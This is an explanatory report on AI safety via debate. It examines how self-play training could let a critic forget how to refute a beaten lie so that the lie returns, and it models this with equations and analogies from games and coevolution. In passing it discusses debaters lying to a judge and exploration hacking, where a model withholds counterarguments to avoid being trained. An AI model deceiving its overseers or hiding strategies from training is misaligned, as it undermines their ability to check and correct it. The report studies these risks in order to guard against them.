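# Forgetting and cycling in self-play debate training when beaten lies disappear

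## How debaters are trained by self-play and how a beaten lie could return

Debate training is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue about a question before a judge, and reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely) strengthens the behaviour that won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. A person who would never find the flaw in a long proof may still recognise it when a debater points to the faulty line.

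Their paper also briefly discusses whether training would be stable. It raises the concern that debaters that have become honest might lose the ability to expose lies, and that lying would then start to win debates again.

### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point where the argument stopped, rather than compare every possible destination.

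Another of their examples shows better why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the prime numbers below some enormous number. The debater must also say how many fall in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be false too. The opponent names a half with a false count, the debater splits that half again, and so on until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. The judge does almost no work, but the opponent does a great deal because it must correctly name a half with a false count at every split.

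In self-play, each debater trains against a copy of itself, usually the current one, so its opponent is about as strong as it is. In some later designs, one debater, the proposer, gives and defends an answer, and the other, the critic, argues against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this design at Google DeepMind for mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The judge was a smaller language model that stayed frozen throughout training. It voted eight times on each debate, and the debaters split the reward in proportion to the votes, so six votes for the solution gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

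### Optimal play and trained play

Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say whether this is true is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own). *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) makes a related claim precise. For the questions its protocols cover, the debater on the correct side has a strategy that runs within a fixed limit on computing time and keeps its chance of winning above a set level whatever the opponent does.

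Such a strategy can exist without training ever arriving at it, or staying there. Training produces a set of weights, and the weights reflect the debates that the model has recently had. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, keep these matters apart. Working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, they outlined the argument a developer would need in order to show that a debate-trained research agent is safe. The developer must show that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, and must show separately that the model is mostly honest there. They define the equilibrium over whole policies, that is, over what the weights would do in every debate that could arise. A critic with no answer to some lie is therefore out of equilibrium even if nobody tells the lie, because the proposer could raise its reward by starting to tell it. (If the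 lie works on only a few questions the gain is small, and an *approximate* equilibrium has room for it.)

The reward does little to close this gap. Against an honest proposer, a critic that could refute the lie earns the same reward as one that could not, because the refutation never comes up, so the critic can lose the skill without losing reward. Irving and colleagues described a possible sequence in which both debaters become honest while still knowing how to point out flaws, then forget how to do so, or at least how to point out lies, and then one of them goes back to lying and "wins for a while". They knew of no theory showing that self-play should settle stably on optimal play, though they took some encouragement from its record in games such as Go.

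This kind of forgetting is usually called catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses a learned skill because later training changes the weights the skill depends on. Cycling means the return of strategies that lost and dropped out earlier in training.

### One lie through the loop

Suppose a training question asks for every solution of x² − 9 = 5(x − 3). The proposer factorises the left side into (x − 3)(x + 3), cancels x − 3 from both sides, gets x + 3 = 5, and answers that x = 2 is the only solution. This is false, because x = 3 also makes both sides equal. The proposer lost that solution by cancelling x − 3, which means dividing by zero when x = 3. The reward depends only on the verdict, so it doesn't matter whether the model "knew" the answer was false. In this setting, a lie is any false answer or argument that a debater presents as true.

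Early in training, the judge follows the algebra line by line, finds each step familiar and accepts the answer. The critic raises only a vague objection and loses. The proposer gets the reward, and the updates make the cancelling trick more likely on this equation and others like it. Because the trick now appears often, the critic gets many attempts at answering it, and some happen to suggest putting x = 3 into the original equation. The judge checks this in one line and rejects the answer, the critic gets the reward, and this soon becomes the critic's standard reply. The trick then loses nearly every time while the full answer, 2 and 3, survives criticism, so the proposer shifts to the full answer. After enough updates, no transcript contains the trick.

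Self-play makes its own training data, and it no longer produces debates containing the division-by-zero trick. The critic is therefore no longer rewarded for pointing out the division by zero, and no update maintains that reply. Meanwhile, the critic may be learning to attack skipped steps or ambiguous wording, and these lessons alter weights on which the old reply relied. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting during further training to drift on the old data, and reports that continued training on such data, or on substitutes that the model generates itself, greatly reduces it. In the debate loop, the old data are the debates that contained the trick. Putting stored examples of them back into the current batches would be replay.

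Models sample their answers with some randomness, so the trick can turn up again by chance. If the critic has forgotten how to refute it, the trick wins, the reward makes it more likely, and the critic has to learn the reply again. A judge that had learned from the earlier refutations might reject the trick without the critic's help, but a frozen judge still accepts it.

The weakest step in this argument is probably the assumption that the critic forgets how to refute a lie once the lie disappears. Putting a candidate value back into an equation catches many kinds of error, so a critic that keeps using this check elsewhere may still be able to refute this lie without practising against it. A refutation that depends on a peculiar fact and works against only one lie seems more likely to be forgotten.

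A critic can also fail against a lie because it never found the refutation. Buhl and colleagues discuss several possible causes. One is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies, such as giving counterarguments that it conceals from people, so that training cannot reinforce them. Training may also get stuck in a local minimum. Or the lie may be an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can locate with any feasible amount of computation. None of these involves forgetting, and training gives debaters no reason to stop telling a lie that has never been refuted, since it keeps winning. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, can distinguish these cases from forgetting. If an earlier critic beats the lie and the current critic does not, the critic has forgotten something.

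### A cycle or a hidden weakness

Once the critic's reply to a trick has decayed, the outcome depends on how often the proposer still tries the trick. If the proposer tries it now and then, the result is a cycle in which the trick wins, becomes more common, and gives the critic many chances to relearn the reply. But training may have made the trick so improbable that it never appears in a batch. In that case the lie does not return during training, but the critic remains unable to answer it, and this weakness shows only when someone tells the lie.

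Ordinary training curves would not reveal the weakness, because the proposer's answers are right and the win rate is steady. Kenton and colleagues point out that the win rate in self-play can also stay steady while both players are still changing, so they tested each player against earlier and later checkpoints of the other (cross-play) and saw no clear cycling. One check that Buhl and colleagues suggest for exploration hacking is to freeze the proposer, keep training the critic, and see whether the proposer's reward falls. This would miss a forgotten refutation, because a frozen honest proposer never tells the lie. Freezing the critic and training the proposer against it would be more likely to reveal the gap.

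How much a hidden weakness matters depends on what happens after training. In the 2018 proposal, the trained model can answer questions without debate, so a critic that can't rebut the trick does no harm as long as the answers stay honest. Buhl and colleagues want debate to continue during deployment, both to check the agent's answers and actions and to keep training it. An unfamiliar kind of question could then bring the trick back when the critic hasn't practised rebutting it for a long time. Irving and colleagues made much the same point about debaters that might try to manipulate the judge. Safety could come from the debaters staying honest, or from debate correcting a sudden large defection. They wrote that if only the first holds, the system is probably not stable under large perturbations.

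Cycling in games often has a cause other than forgetting, and debate may not share it. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play assumes a player that beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a player that always switches to whatever beats the last choice goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, even with a perfect memory. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, debate has a strategy that no lie can beat, which is to be honest and remember how to refute every lie. An old lie could then work again only if the debater lost part of that strategy. If lies are not easier to refute for some judge or some class of questions, both causes could operate at once, and it would be hard to tell them apart from a win-rate curve.

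Game researchers often guard against old strategies returning by using an opponent pool, a store of past checkpoints from which training draws some of its opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its current weights and 20% against past versions. The developers feared that an agent trained only to beat its immediate predecessor would forget how to play against anyone else. Irving and colleagues mention such pools as a possible guard against the bad cycle in debate, but say that they offer no guarantees and are not always necessary. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used a pool, but later versions did not.

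### Assigned and chosen answers

Which lies can disappear during training depends on whether debaters choose the answers they defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) assigned the answers. Two copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters debated multiple-choice questions about short stories, and the judge could see only the parts of each story that they quoted. In every debate, one copy defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, so a false answer was always present, however good the debaters became. Only a particular argument for it could disappear, such as an out-of-context quotation that opponents had learned to expose.

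The training procedure Arnesen and colleagues used also limited forgetting, whether or not they designed it to. It had two rounds. Each round produced pairs of speeches, with estimates of how well each speech persuaded the judge. For the second round, they combined the new pairs with those from the first and trained again from the same starting model. Arguments from the first round therefore stayed in the training set even if the debaters had since stopped making them.

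Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, and both may defend the same one. One reason was to avoid explicitly training a model to deceive. (They did assign a liar in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, but this was to test whether honesty wins, and it used a search algorithm instead of trained debaters.) As a side effect of this free choice, false answers can become rare. The better the training works on some kind of question, the less practice debaters get at refuting false answers to it.

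Kenton and colleagues use a mixed design in which the proposer chooses its answer and the critic is always rewarded when that answer is rejected. False claims persist in these debates partly because the proposer keeps making mistakes on hard problems. Even at its best, it got about a quarter of the held-out problems wrong. When the proposer is right, the critic has to argue for a false verdict, so false objections replace false answers. The main version of the protocol gave the proposer no chance to practise refuting these objections, but another version added a rebuttal. The critic therefore always has errors to catch, but they are the errors of a model working at the edge of its ability. The cancelling trick belongs to an easy equation that the proposer mastered long ago, and practice on hard problems may or may not preserve the ability to refute it.

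### One model in both roles

Kenton and colleagues used a single set of weights for both debaters, with a different prompt for each role. Roughly half of each batch used to train these weights came from the proposer's side and half from the critic's. Irving and colleagues had favoured sharing weights because it keeps the debaters equally strong, and a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Kenton and colleagues note that sharing may cause the two roles to interfere with each other's learning. Separate weights would double the memory needed.

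Sharing weights between the proposer and the critic could speed up or slow down the loss of a refutation. Every update that improves the proposer's answers also changes the weights that store the critic's reply, so the reply can decay even when the critic's own training doesn't affect it. But a proposer that solves x² − 9 = 5(x − 3) correctly has to keep allowing for the case where x − 3 is zero, which is most of what the refutation needs. The critic could still lose the habit of pointing this out in a way that convinces the judge, and that loss can matter. When Irving and colleagues considered letting each debater read the other's internal activations, they expected intentional lies to become trivial to discover, but not necessarily to refute.

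If the shared model loses the knowledge itself, both roles lose it because they run on the same weights. The proposer starts to cancel x − 3 by mistake, and the critic does not detect the error. The old false answer then returns without any debater having tried out a lie.

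## A mathematical model of lost practice and returning lies

Whether a beaten lie comes back, and how soon, depends on how fast the critic forgets compared with how fast the two sides learn. Two equations, written for this report, illustrate this relationship. The numbers in the worked case are invented.

### The two equations

Take a single lie, such as the cancelling trick. Let x be the share of debates in which the proposer tells it, with an honest answer in all the others. Let s be the chance that the critic refutes the lie when it appears, and h the chance that an honest answer wins. The judge never changes and accepts the lie unless the critic refutes it, so the lie wins with probability 1 − s. If x′ and s′ stand for the change in x and s per training step, the model is:

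x′ = ηx(1 − x)(1 − s − h)

s′ = αx(1 − s) − δs

The last bracket in the first equation is the lie's win rate minus the honest answer's. While this difference is positive, the proposer wins more often by lying, and x grows. The factor x(1 − x) makes x change slowly when either option is rare, because training can only reinforce answers that the proposer gives. The constant η sets how fast the proposer learns.

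This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to its payoff minus the average payoff. It suits a proposer that already has both behaviours and only changes how often it uses each. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed reweighting of this general kind. They trained only the weights on a fixed set of behaviours and proved that the weight of every behaviour with a lower payoff than the best one shrinks to zero. They also produced the effect in a small language model, which they fine-tuned to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" otherwise. After reinforcement learning on questions that only Alice answered helpfully, the model answered as Alice almost every time.

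In the second equation, the term αx(1 − s) represents practice. The critic can practise only when the lie appears, and it improves in proportion to how often it still fails, with α as its learning speed. The term δs represents decay, as updates from all the other debates reduce the skill by a fraction δ at every step.

### With and without decay

If δ is zero, s can only rise, so the critic never forgets a refutation it has learned. The lie spreads until s passes 1 − h. Honest answers then win more often than the lie, and the lie dies out.

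The critic doesn't become perfect, though. Suppose h is 0.5, the lie starts out rare and the critic can't refute it at first. Solving the two equations shows that the critic's skill stops rising at about 80%, whatever the two learning speeds, because the lie becomes too rare for the critic to keep learning from it. With α and η equal, the critic would reach 99% only if the lie appeared in about 73% of debates at the start, which might happen if the proposer already made the mistake habitually before training.

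If δ is above zero, the lie's absence is no longer safe. The skill decays until s falls below 1 − h, and from then on lying pays again. Setting both equations to zero gives the point where the two sides balance:

s* = 1 − h

x* = δ(1 − h)/(αh)

At s* the lie and the honest answer win equally often, so training doesn't push the proposer toward either one. At x* the lie appears just often enough for practice to cancel decay. The proposer's speed η affects the path the system takes to this equilibrium but doesn't change the values of s* and x*.

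For small δ, the path spirals inward. The critic's skill lags behind the rate of lying, so it keeps falling for a while after lying starts to increase and keeps rising after lying starts to decrease. Near the balance point, one full swing takes about 2π/√(ηδ(1 − h)) steps, and the swings shrink at a rate of δ/(2h) per step. Dulac's criterion, a standard test for two-variable systems, rules out a cycle that repeats forever. Any start with some lying and some honesty eventually spirals in to the balance point, although it may take a long time.

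A system at x* could easily be mistaken for the approximate equilibrium that Buhl and colleagues ask for, because almost every answer is honest and nothing is changing. But its critic would still fail against the lie a fraction h of the time.

### A worked case

Let h be 0.5, which is what two equally good honest debaters would get against each other. Let α and η both be 1, and let δ be 0.001, so the critic loses a thousandth of its skill at each step. With η at 1, the proposer quickly takes up lies that work, and a rare lie that nobody refutes grows by about 65% a step.

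The lie then settles at 0.1% of debates, after swings around that level that each last about 280 steps and are about a quarter smaller than the last. A skill that starts at 99% and gets no practice falls to 50% in about 683 steps. The fall takes 466 steps from 80%, the level at which learning stopped in the case without decay.

A reliable judge that rejects most false objections would raise h. The table compares the first case with one where honest answers win 90% of the time and everything else is the same.

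| Quantity | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's success against the lie at balance (s*) | 50% | 10% |
| Share of debates with the lie at balance (x*) | 0.1% | 0.011% |
| Frequency of the lie at 512 debates a step | one every 2 steps | one every 18 steps |
| Length of one swing near balance | about 280 steps | about 630 steps |
| Time for an unpractised skill to fall from 99% to s* | about 683 steps | about 2,293 steps |

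A higher h makes the lie rarer and slower to return, but it also lets the critic get much worse before training responds. With h at 0.9, lying gives the proposer no advantage until the critic fails nine times in ten, so a proposer that told the lie during deployment would usually get away with it.

Training moves in separate updates, whereas the equations describe smooth change. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the replicator equation can move away from its equilibrium when simulated in discrete steps. Here, decay damps the swings somewhat. In the first case, discrete updates weaken this damping by about a quarter, so the swings still shrink, but they would grow if η were above about 4.

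### When the lie is too rare to sample

At 512 debates a step, x* means about one lie every two steps, and around 60% of steps contain no lie. Whether the critic gets practice therefore depends a good deal on luck. *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper* (2015), citing earlier work, reports a related effect in which players learn from a finite sample of their opponents' moves and the resulting noise can either sustain cycles or remove them. In debate training, a run of steps without the lie could push the system away from balance and restart swings that would otherwise have faded, or the lie could disappear altogether.

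After a large swing, the lie is more likely to drop out of training than to return. If the lie's share starts at 0.1% and the critic's success rate at 99%, the equations cut the lie's share by a factor of more than 10^64 by the time the critic's success rate has fallen to 50%. The share returns to 0.1% after about 1,570 steps, when the critic's success rate is down to 21%, but only because a smooth equation can hold a share that small and grow it again. A training run with 512 debates per step would have stopped producing the lie long before then. The critic's success rate would keep falling, to below 1% after 5,000 steps, and the weakness would stay hidden because the lie no longer appeared in training.

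How quickly a beaten lie becomes rare also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared the replicator equation with the standard softmax policy gradient, which trains a model by adjusting a score for each option. The policy gradient has an extra factor equal to the option's current probability, so options that are already rare change very slowly. They illustrated this with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails afterwards, and the policy-gradient learner was slow to start playing tails again.

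For a choice between one lie and one honest answer, their equation replaces x(1 − x) with 2x²(1 − x)². The balance point stays the same, but beaten lies disappear much more slowly. A lie that the critic refutes 99% of the time takes about 1,030 steps to fall from half of all debates to 0.1%, compared with 14 under the replicator equation. A proposer that follows their equation would therefore give the critic practice against a beaten lie for much longer. In the worked case, the repeated swings disappear and the system drifts back to balance. Algorithms for training language models adjust the gradient in other ways, so neither equation necessarily describes them exactly.

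### How much replay would be enough

Now add stored debates containing the lie, and let r be their number as a share of the current debates. If the critic learns as much from a stored debate as from a live one, the second equation becomes:

s′ = α(x + r)(1 − s) − δs

When the proposer has stopped lying, x is zero and the critic's skill settles at αr/(αr + δ). This is at least 1 − h exactly when r is at least x*. In the worked case, one stored debate per thousand is enough to keep the lie from becoming profitable. With a smaller r, the rate of lying in live debates settles at x* − r instead of x*.

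The critic needs to refute the lie only half the time to keep it unprofitable. Holding the skill at 90% takes a replay share of 0.9%, and holding it at 99% takes 9.9%. A developer who mainly wants to stop lies from coming back during training therefore needs far less replay than one who wants a dependable critic in deployment.

The replay share needed also grows with the number of lies. If practice against one lie does nothing for the others, K lies with the same constants need a total share of K times x*, so a hundred lies would need 10%. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against its past versions. A replay share of that size would keep 200 such lies at the break-even point, or about 22 at a refutation rate of 90%. The comparison is loose because a past version of a Dota player brings a whole style of play, while a stored lie brings one false argument. Without any replay, the same calculation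 applies to live lies, so at balance about a tenth of debates would contain one of the hundred.

### Practice without a learning signal

In the model so far, the critic learns from every debate that contains the lie. Under some common training methods, the critic no longer learns from every such debate once it is good enough, even if the proposer keeps lying.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models to reason, has the model make several attempts at the same prompt. It reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. For a critic, the prompt might be a debate in which the proposer has just told the lie, and the attempts might be eight replies. If all eight convince the judge, their scores all equal the average and the group produces no update.

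Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often all attempts in a group get the same result when each attempt either succeeds or fails. With success rate p and G attempts, the probability is p^G + (1 − p)^G. If a critic wins 99% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight attempts are mixed and so provide a learning signal. The updates that do occur are also smaller, because their size depends on how evenly the group splits. In their simplest case, a model with one adjustable parameter, their formula gives an average update at 99% that is about one eighteenth of its size at 50%.

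Unanimous groups are common on real problems too. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and calculated that 44% would give no signal in groups of eight. In a simulated training run, the share of such groups rose towards 100% as the model mastered more problems. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* describes the same effect between players of unequal strength. When a player almost always beats a weak opponent, further training against that opponent barely changes the player.

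Some efficiency measures go further and remove the mastered prompts. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt has the same result and samples more prompts to replace them. According to a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a model that succeeds 99% of the time needs about 100 attempts on average to produce at least one success and one failure. That paper's own method gives such prompts low priority. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts the success rate before the model makes any attempts, and keeps only prompts of intermediate difficulty. These are sensible ways to save computation when the aim is to solve new problems, but in debate training they could also filter out stored lies included in the batch to maintain a skill.

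A group without a reward signal may still change the weights, because many methods add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 maths problems that a small model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. If a critic's reference model dates from before debate training, it never learned the refutation, so the penalty could itself contribute to decay.

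The loss of signal partly corrects itself, but only while the proposer still tells the lie. A critic whose success rate slips from 99% to 90% gets a mixed group about 57% of the time, and the extra updates push its skill back up. Graded rewards would also reduce the problem. Under the vote-based split that Kenton and colleagues used, two successful replies could get different rewards, though replies that won every vote would still get the same one.

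### Cycles that need no forgetting

The cycling in rock-paper-scissors has a different cause, the payoffs. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the difference between the players' ratings decides the result. In the cyclic part, a player's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by losses to others. The paper's standard example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game, where each player is a point on a disc and beats any player less than half a turn ahead of it in one fixed direction. A self-play learner in this game moves in a circle.

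Perfect memory doesn't stop such a cycle. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied learners that add up what each option would have earned over the entire past and favour the options with the highest totals. They proved that in games like matching pennies, where both players use every option at equilibrium, almost every run repeatedly returns close to its starting point. The learners' average shortfall against the best single choice in hindsight still goes to zero, and their average play converges to the equilibrium, but their play at any given moment keeps circling.

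A lie told to a reliable judge has a different structure, because a valid refutation beats it and the proposer has no other strategy that punishes the critic for knowing the refutation. If δ is zero, the lie therefore disappears and does not return. Decay creates a cycle because the critic keeps its skill at refuting the lie only while the proposer tells it, and the proposer gains by lying only when the critic is out of practice. The two sides' interests are then opposed somewhat as in matching pennies.

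A fallible judge can create the other kind of cycle, in which neither side forgets anything. Suppose the judge rejects long answers when the critic complains about padding, and short answers when the critic complains about missing steps. While the critic complains about padding, the proposer does better with short answers. The critic then switches to complaining about missing steps, the proposer goes back to long answers, and the critic returns to its first complaint. This can happen whether or not the answers are true. A lie that needs a long answer to sound convincing could disappear when the proposer switches to short answers and return when it switches back.

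Theory gives only partial protection here. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows for judges whose decisions are partly random, but leaves to future work the case where people make systematic errors on certain questions and debaters exploit them.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proves that long cycles exist in any game where players can exchange a lot of information before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Go, for example, contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof constructs players that first signal their identities through their moves, then look up who is supposed to win and play accordingly, losing on purpose if necessary. Debaters could presumably do the same through text if one of them can concede, so debate would have long cycles too. But training to win pushes debaters away from strategies that lose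 on purpose, so the theorem is of little use for predicting which cycles training would meet.

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with cycles widest among middling players and narrower towards the strongest, where skill decides most results. To test what this means for learning, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above some critical size, nearly all the populations playing real games converged on the best strategy. In the disc game, no size was enough, while in a game with ratings and no cycles, a single opponent was enough. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) examined the link between cycles and population size in real chess data, and notes that the population size needed does not always match the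 size of the largest group of strategies that form cycles.

If debate with a good judge is mostly transitive, training may not need a large opponent pool to handle cycles in the game, but it would still need some source of old lies to handle forgetting. Giving the current critic its old refutation back, for example in its prompt, could help distinguish forgetting from cycling. If the critic then beats the returned lie and does no worse in other debates, forgetting is the better explanation. In the example with long and short answers, a critic that revived the old complaint would win some debates and lose others.

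### What the model leaves out

The equations let a critic with no skill start learning as soon as it meets the lie. Reinforcement learning can only reward a refutation that the critic happens to produce, so the practice term should perhaps be αxs(1 − s). In the worked case, that change doubles x* to 0.2%. It also makes recovery very slow for a critic whose skill has fallen close to zero. The model treats h as fixed, though a critic that gets better at false objections would lower it. It also assumes a constant rate of decay, when actual forgetting might be quick at first and then level off, or depend on what the other debates teach. Finally, it leaves out the effects of sharing weights between the two roles.

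The model's most important omission is transfer between lies, since one check, such as substituting an answer back into the equation, can refute many of them. Suppose practice against one lie also gives a tenth as much practice against every other lie. The replay needed to keep a hundred lies unprofitable then drops from 10% of debates to about 0.9%, and it never exceeds 1% however many lies there are. Without transfer, a thousand lies would need as many stored debates as live ones. The amount of replay needed therefore depends much more on how many separate skills it takes to refute the lies than on the number of lies.

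## Experiments with forgetting in games and simulated evolution

Researchers studying competitive evolution encountered forgetting about two decades before Irving and colleagues proposed debate training. In competitive evolution, two populations of programs or simulated robots play against each other, and the winners reproduce with small random changes. These changes act much like the decay term in the model above. If players never need a skill against their current opponents, those that have lost it reproduce as well as those that still have it, so the skill can fade from the whole population.

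In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), Rosin and Belew gave two reasons for saving good players, which were to pass on their genes and to test later generations against them. Ordinary selection already does the first. For the second, they introduced a "hall of fame", which keeps the best player from every generation until the run ends. A player that beats the current opponents but loses to many older ones is then less likely to reproduce.

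### Predators, prey and the hall of fame

Nolfi and Floreano, in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, tried the hall of fame on simulated robots in the late 1990s. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predators but could sense objects only within a few centimetres, while the predators had a simple camera. A predator won if it touched the prey within 500 movement steps. Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, with the best 20 robots in each generation producing five offspring apiece. A neural network controlled each robot, with 32 evolving parameters for predators and 22 for prey.

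In the first experiment, each robot competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. Nolfi and Floreano then tested the best robot of every generation against the best opponents of all 100 generations, a form of cross-play. Averaged over ten runs, performance on this test did not improve. Periods of progress ended in sudden drops, and robots from late generations could do badly against opponents from much earlier ones.

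The robots kept returning to the same few strategies. Predators either chased the prey or waited for it to come close, and prey either stayed still near a wall or ran around fast. Chasing works against prey that stay still, running works against chasers, waiting works against runners, and staying still works against predators that wait. In the best run, the prey took up running at generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and took it up again at generations 58 and 98. The predators took up waiting at generation 10, gave it up 28 generations later, and took it up again at generation 57.

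These dates suggest why ten generations of old opponents were too few. Running disappeared for about 22 generations and waiting for about 19, so each strategy had dropped out of the other side's tests well before it came back. A debate opponent pool that kept only recent checkpoints would likewise lose any lie that went unused for longer than the pool kept each checkpoint.

Prey also evolved a more general strategy of circling slowly until their sensors detected a predator and then running. This could in principle work against both predators that chased and predators that waited. But it probably worked less well against each type than a strategy specialised for that type, so selection replaced it with whichever specialised strategy suited the current predators. The problem is milder in debate, where keeping an unused refutation doesn't help a critic but need not hurt it either.

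For the comparison, Nolfi and Floreano changed only the choice of opponents, drawing each robot's ten at random from all previous generations. Over another ten runs, average performance against the full set of opponents rose steadily and ended close to the best possible score. The robots used the same kinds of strategies as before, but switched between them less often and refined them more. Since the number of opponents stayed at ten, the improvement must have come from including much older ones.

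Even in the best run with the hall of fame, the prey went through two periods of losing to most of the predators from a few generations earlier. Nolfi and Floreano point out that as the hall of fame grows, robots face more pressure to beat old opponents and less to beat current ones. At generation 80, for example, only one or two of ten random opponents would come from the last ten generations.

A better sensor also reduced the cycling. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 220-degree view and returned to using opponents from the last ten generations, performance again rose over time, although the predators in the best run declined over the last 20 generations. They had expected the improvement because prey that could see an approaching predator could refine one way of escaping instead of changing strategy. For a critic, the equivalent might be the habit of checking an answer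 by substituting it back into the equation.

A laboratory experiment with yeast provides a cleaner example of a defence lost through disuse. At the start, the yeast carried a virus that produced a toxin and also made the cells immune to it. Over 1,000 generations, the virus first lost the ability to make the toxin, and then the yeast lost its immunity, which no longer helped once the toxin was gone. When the experimenters put the evolved yeast together with its distant ancestor, the ancestor's toxin defeated it. They could see this loss, like a critic's hidden weakness, only by bringing back the old opponent.

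### Saving the players instead of the skill

The hall of fame uses old players as tests, but one current player still has to learn to beat them all. In *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, Ficici and Pollack (2003) used the collection itself as the solution. Their "Nash memory" stores useful strategies the search has found and gives each one a probability, so the collection acts as a single player that picks a strategy at random. They designed this mixture to approach the quality of a Nash equilibrium strategy without ever getting worse, and tested it against the hall of fame on a number game with built-in cycles.

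The guarantee at first covered only symmetric games, in which both sides have the same options. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006), in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, extended the method to games where the options differ, as they do for a proposer and a critic. In both versions, the protection applies to the collection as a whole, so a debate system built this way would keep several old critics and choose among them. Any one critic could still forget a refutation without the system losing it.

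Neural network players are also prone to catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (Qin, Pang and Yu, 2019) proposed keeping the responses to old opponents in separate networks. Each round of training adds a new network and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so they can't forget anything. A selector network then chooses which network acts in each situation. In tests on a simplified poker game, a treasure hunt on a grid and a small real-time strategy game, the paper reported less forgetting and more efficient learning than with the usual methods. Training keeps changing the selector, however, so it could still stop choosing the right network.

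### Uniform sampling from past versions

The simplest way to use an opponent pool is to save a copy of the opponent after each round of training and pick one copy uniformly at random for each game. Qin and colleagues used this rule to train each new network. The rule follows fictitious play, a 1951 method in which a player learns the best response to the average of its opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these responses converges to a Nash equilibrium. The original AlphaGo used a similar pool, adding its current policy every 500 iterations and picking one opponent for each batch of games.

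Under uniform sampling, each saved version gets a smaller share of the games as the pool grows. A strategy that appears in 50 saved versions would feature in 5% of pool games if the pool held 1,000 versions, but in only 0.5% if it held 10,000. Most of the games may also be against opponents that the current player beats easily and learns little from. Larger projects therefore began to favour some past versions over others.

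### OpenAI Five's quality scores

OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against past versions, but it did not choose them uniformly. In the rule that *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets out, each past version i has a quality score qᵢ, and its chance of selection pᵢ is proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ. Every ten iterations, the system adds the current agent to the pool and gives it the highest score there. If a past version beats the current agent, its score doesn't change. If it loses, its score falls, with N standing for the number of versions in the pool:

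qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01/(N pᵢ)

Dividing by pᵢ cancels the effect of how often the system selects version i. If the current agent wins a fraction wᵢ of its games against version i, that version's score falls by an expected pᵢ × wᵢ × 0.01/(N pᵢ) = 0.01wᵢ/N per pool game. The score therefore falls twice as fast for a version that always loses as for one that loses half the time. In a fixed pool of 100 versions, those two scores would take about 20,000 pool games to differ by 1, which would make the system about 2.7 times as likely to select the stronger version.

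The scores never rise, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old version, it becomes more likely to face that version only as the scores of other versions fall. The developers observed that older versions had very low scores while the agent was improving quickly, and that the agent faced a wider range of past versions when progress was slower.

The developers used the pool because they feared forgetting, but the appendix that describes it includes no comparison with a run without the pool. They did run controlled comparisons for other choices, such as batch size and the number of playable characters.

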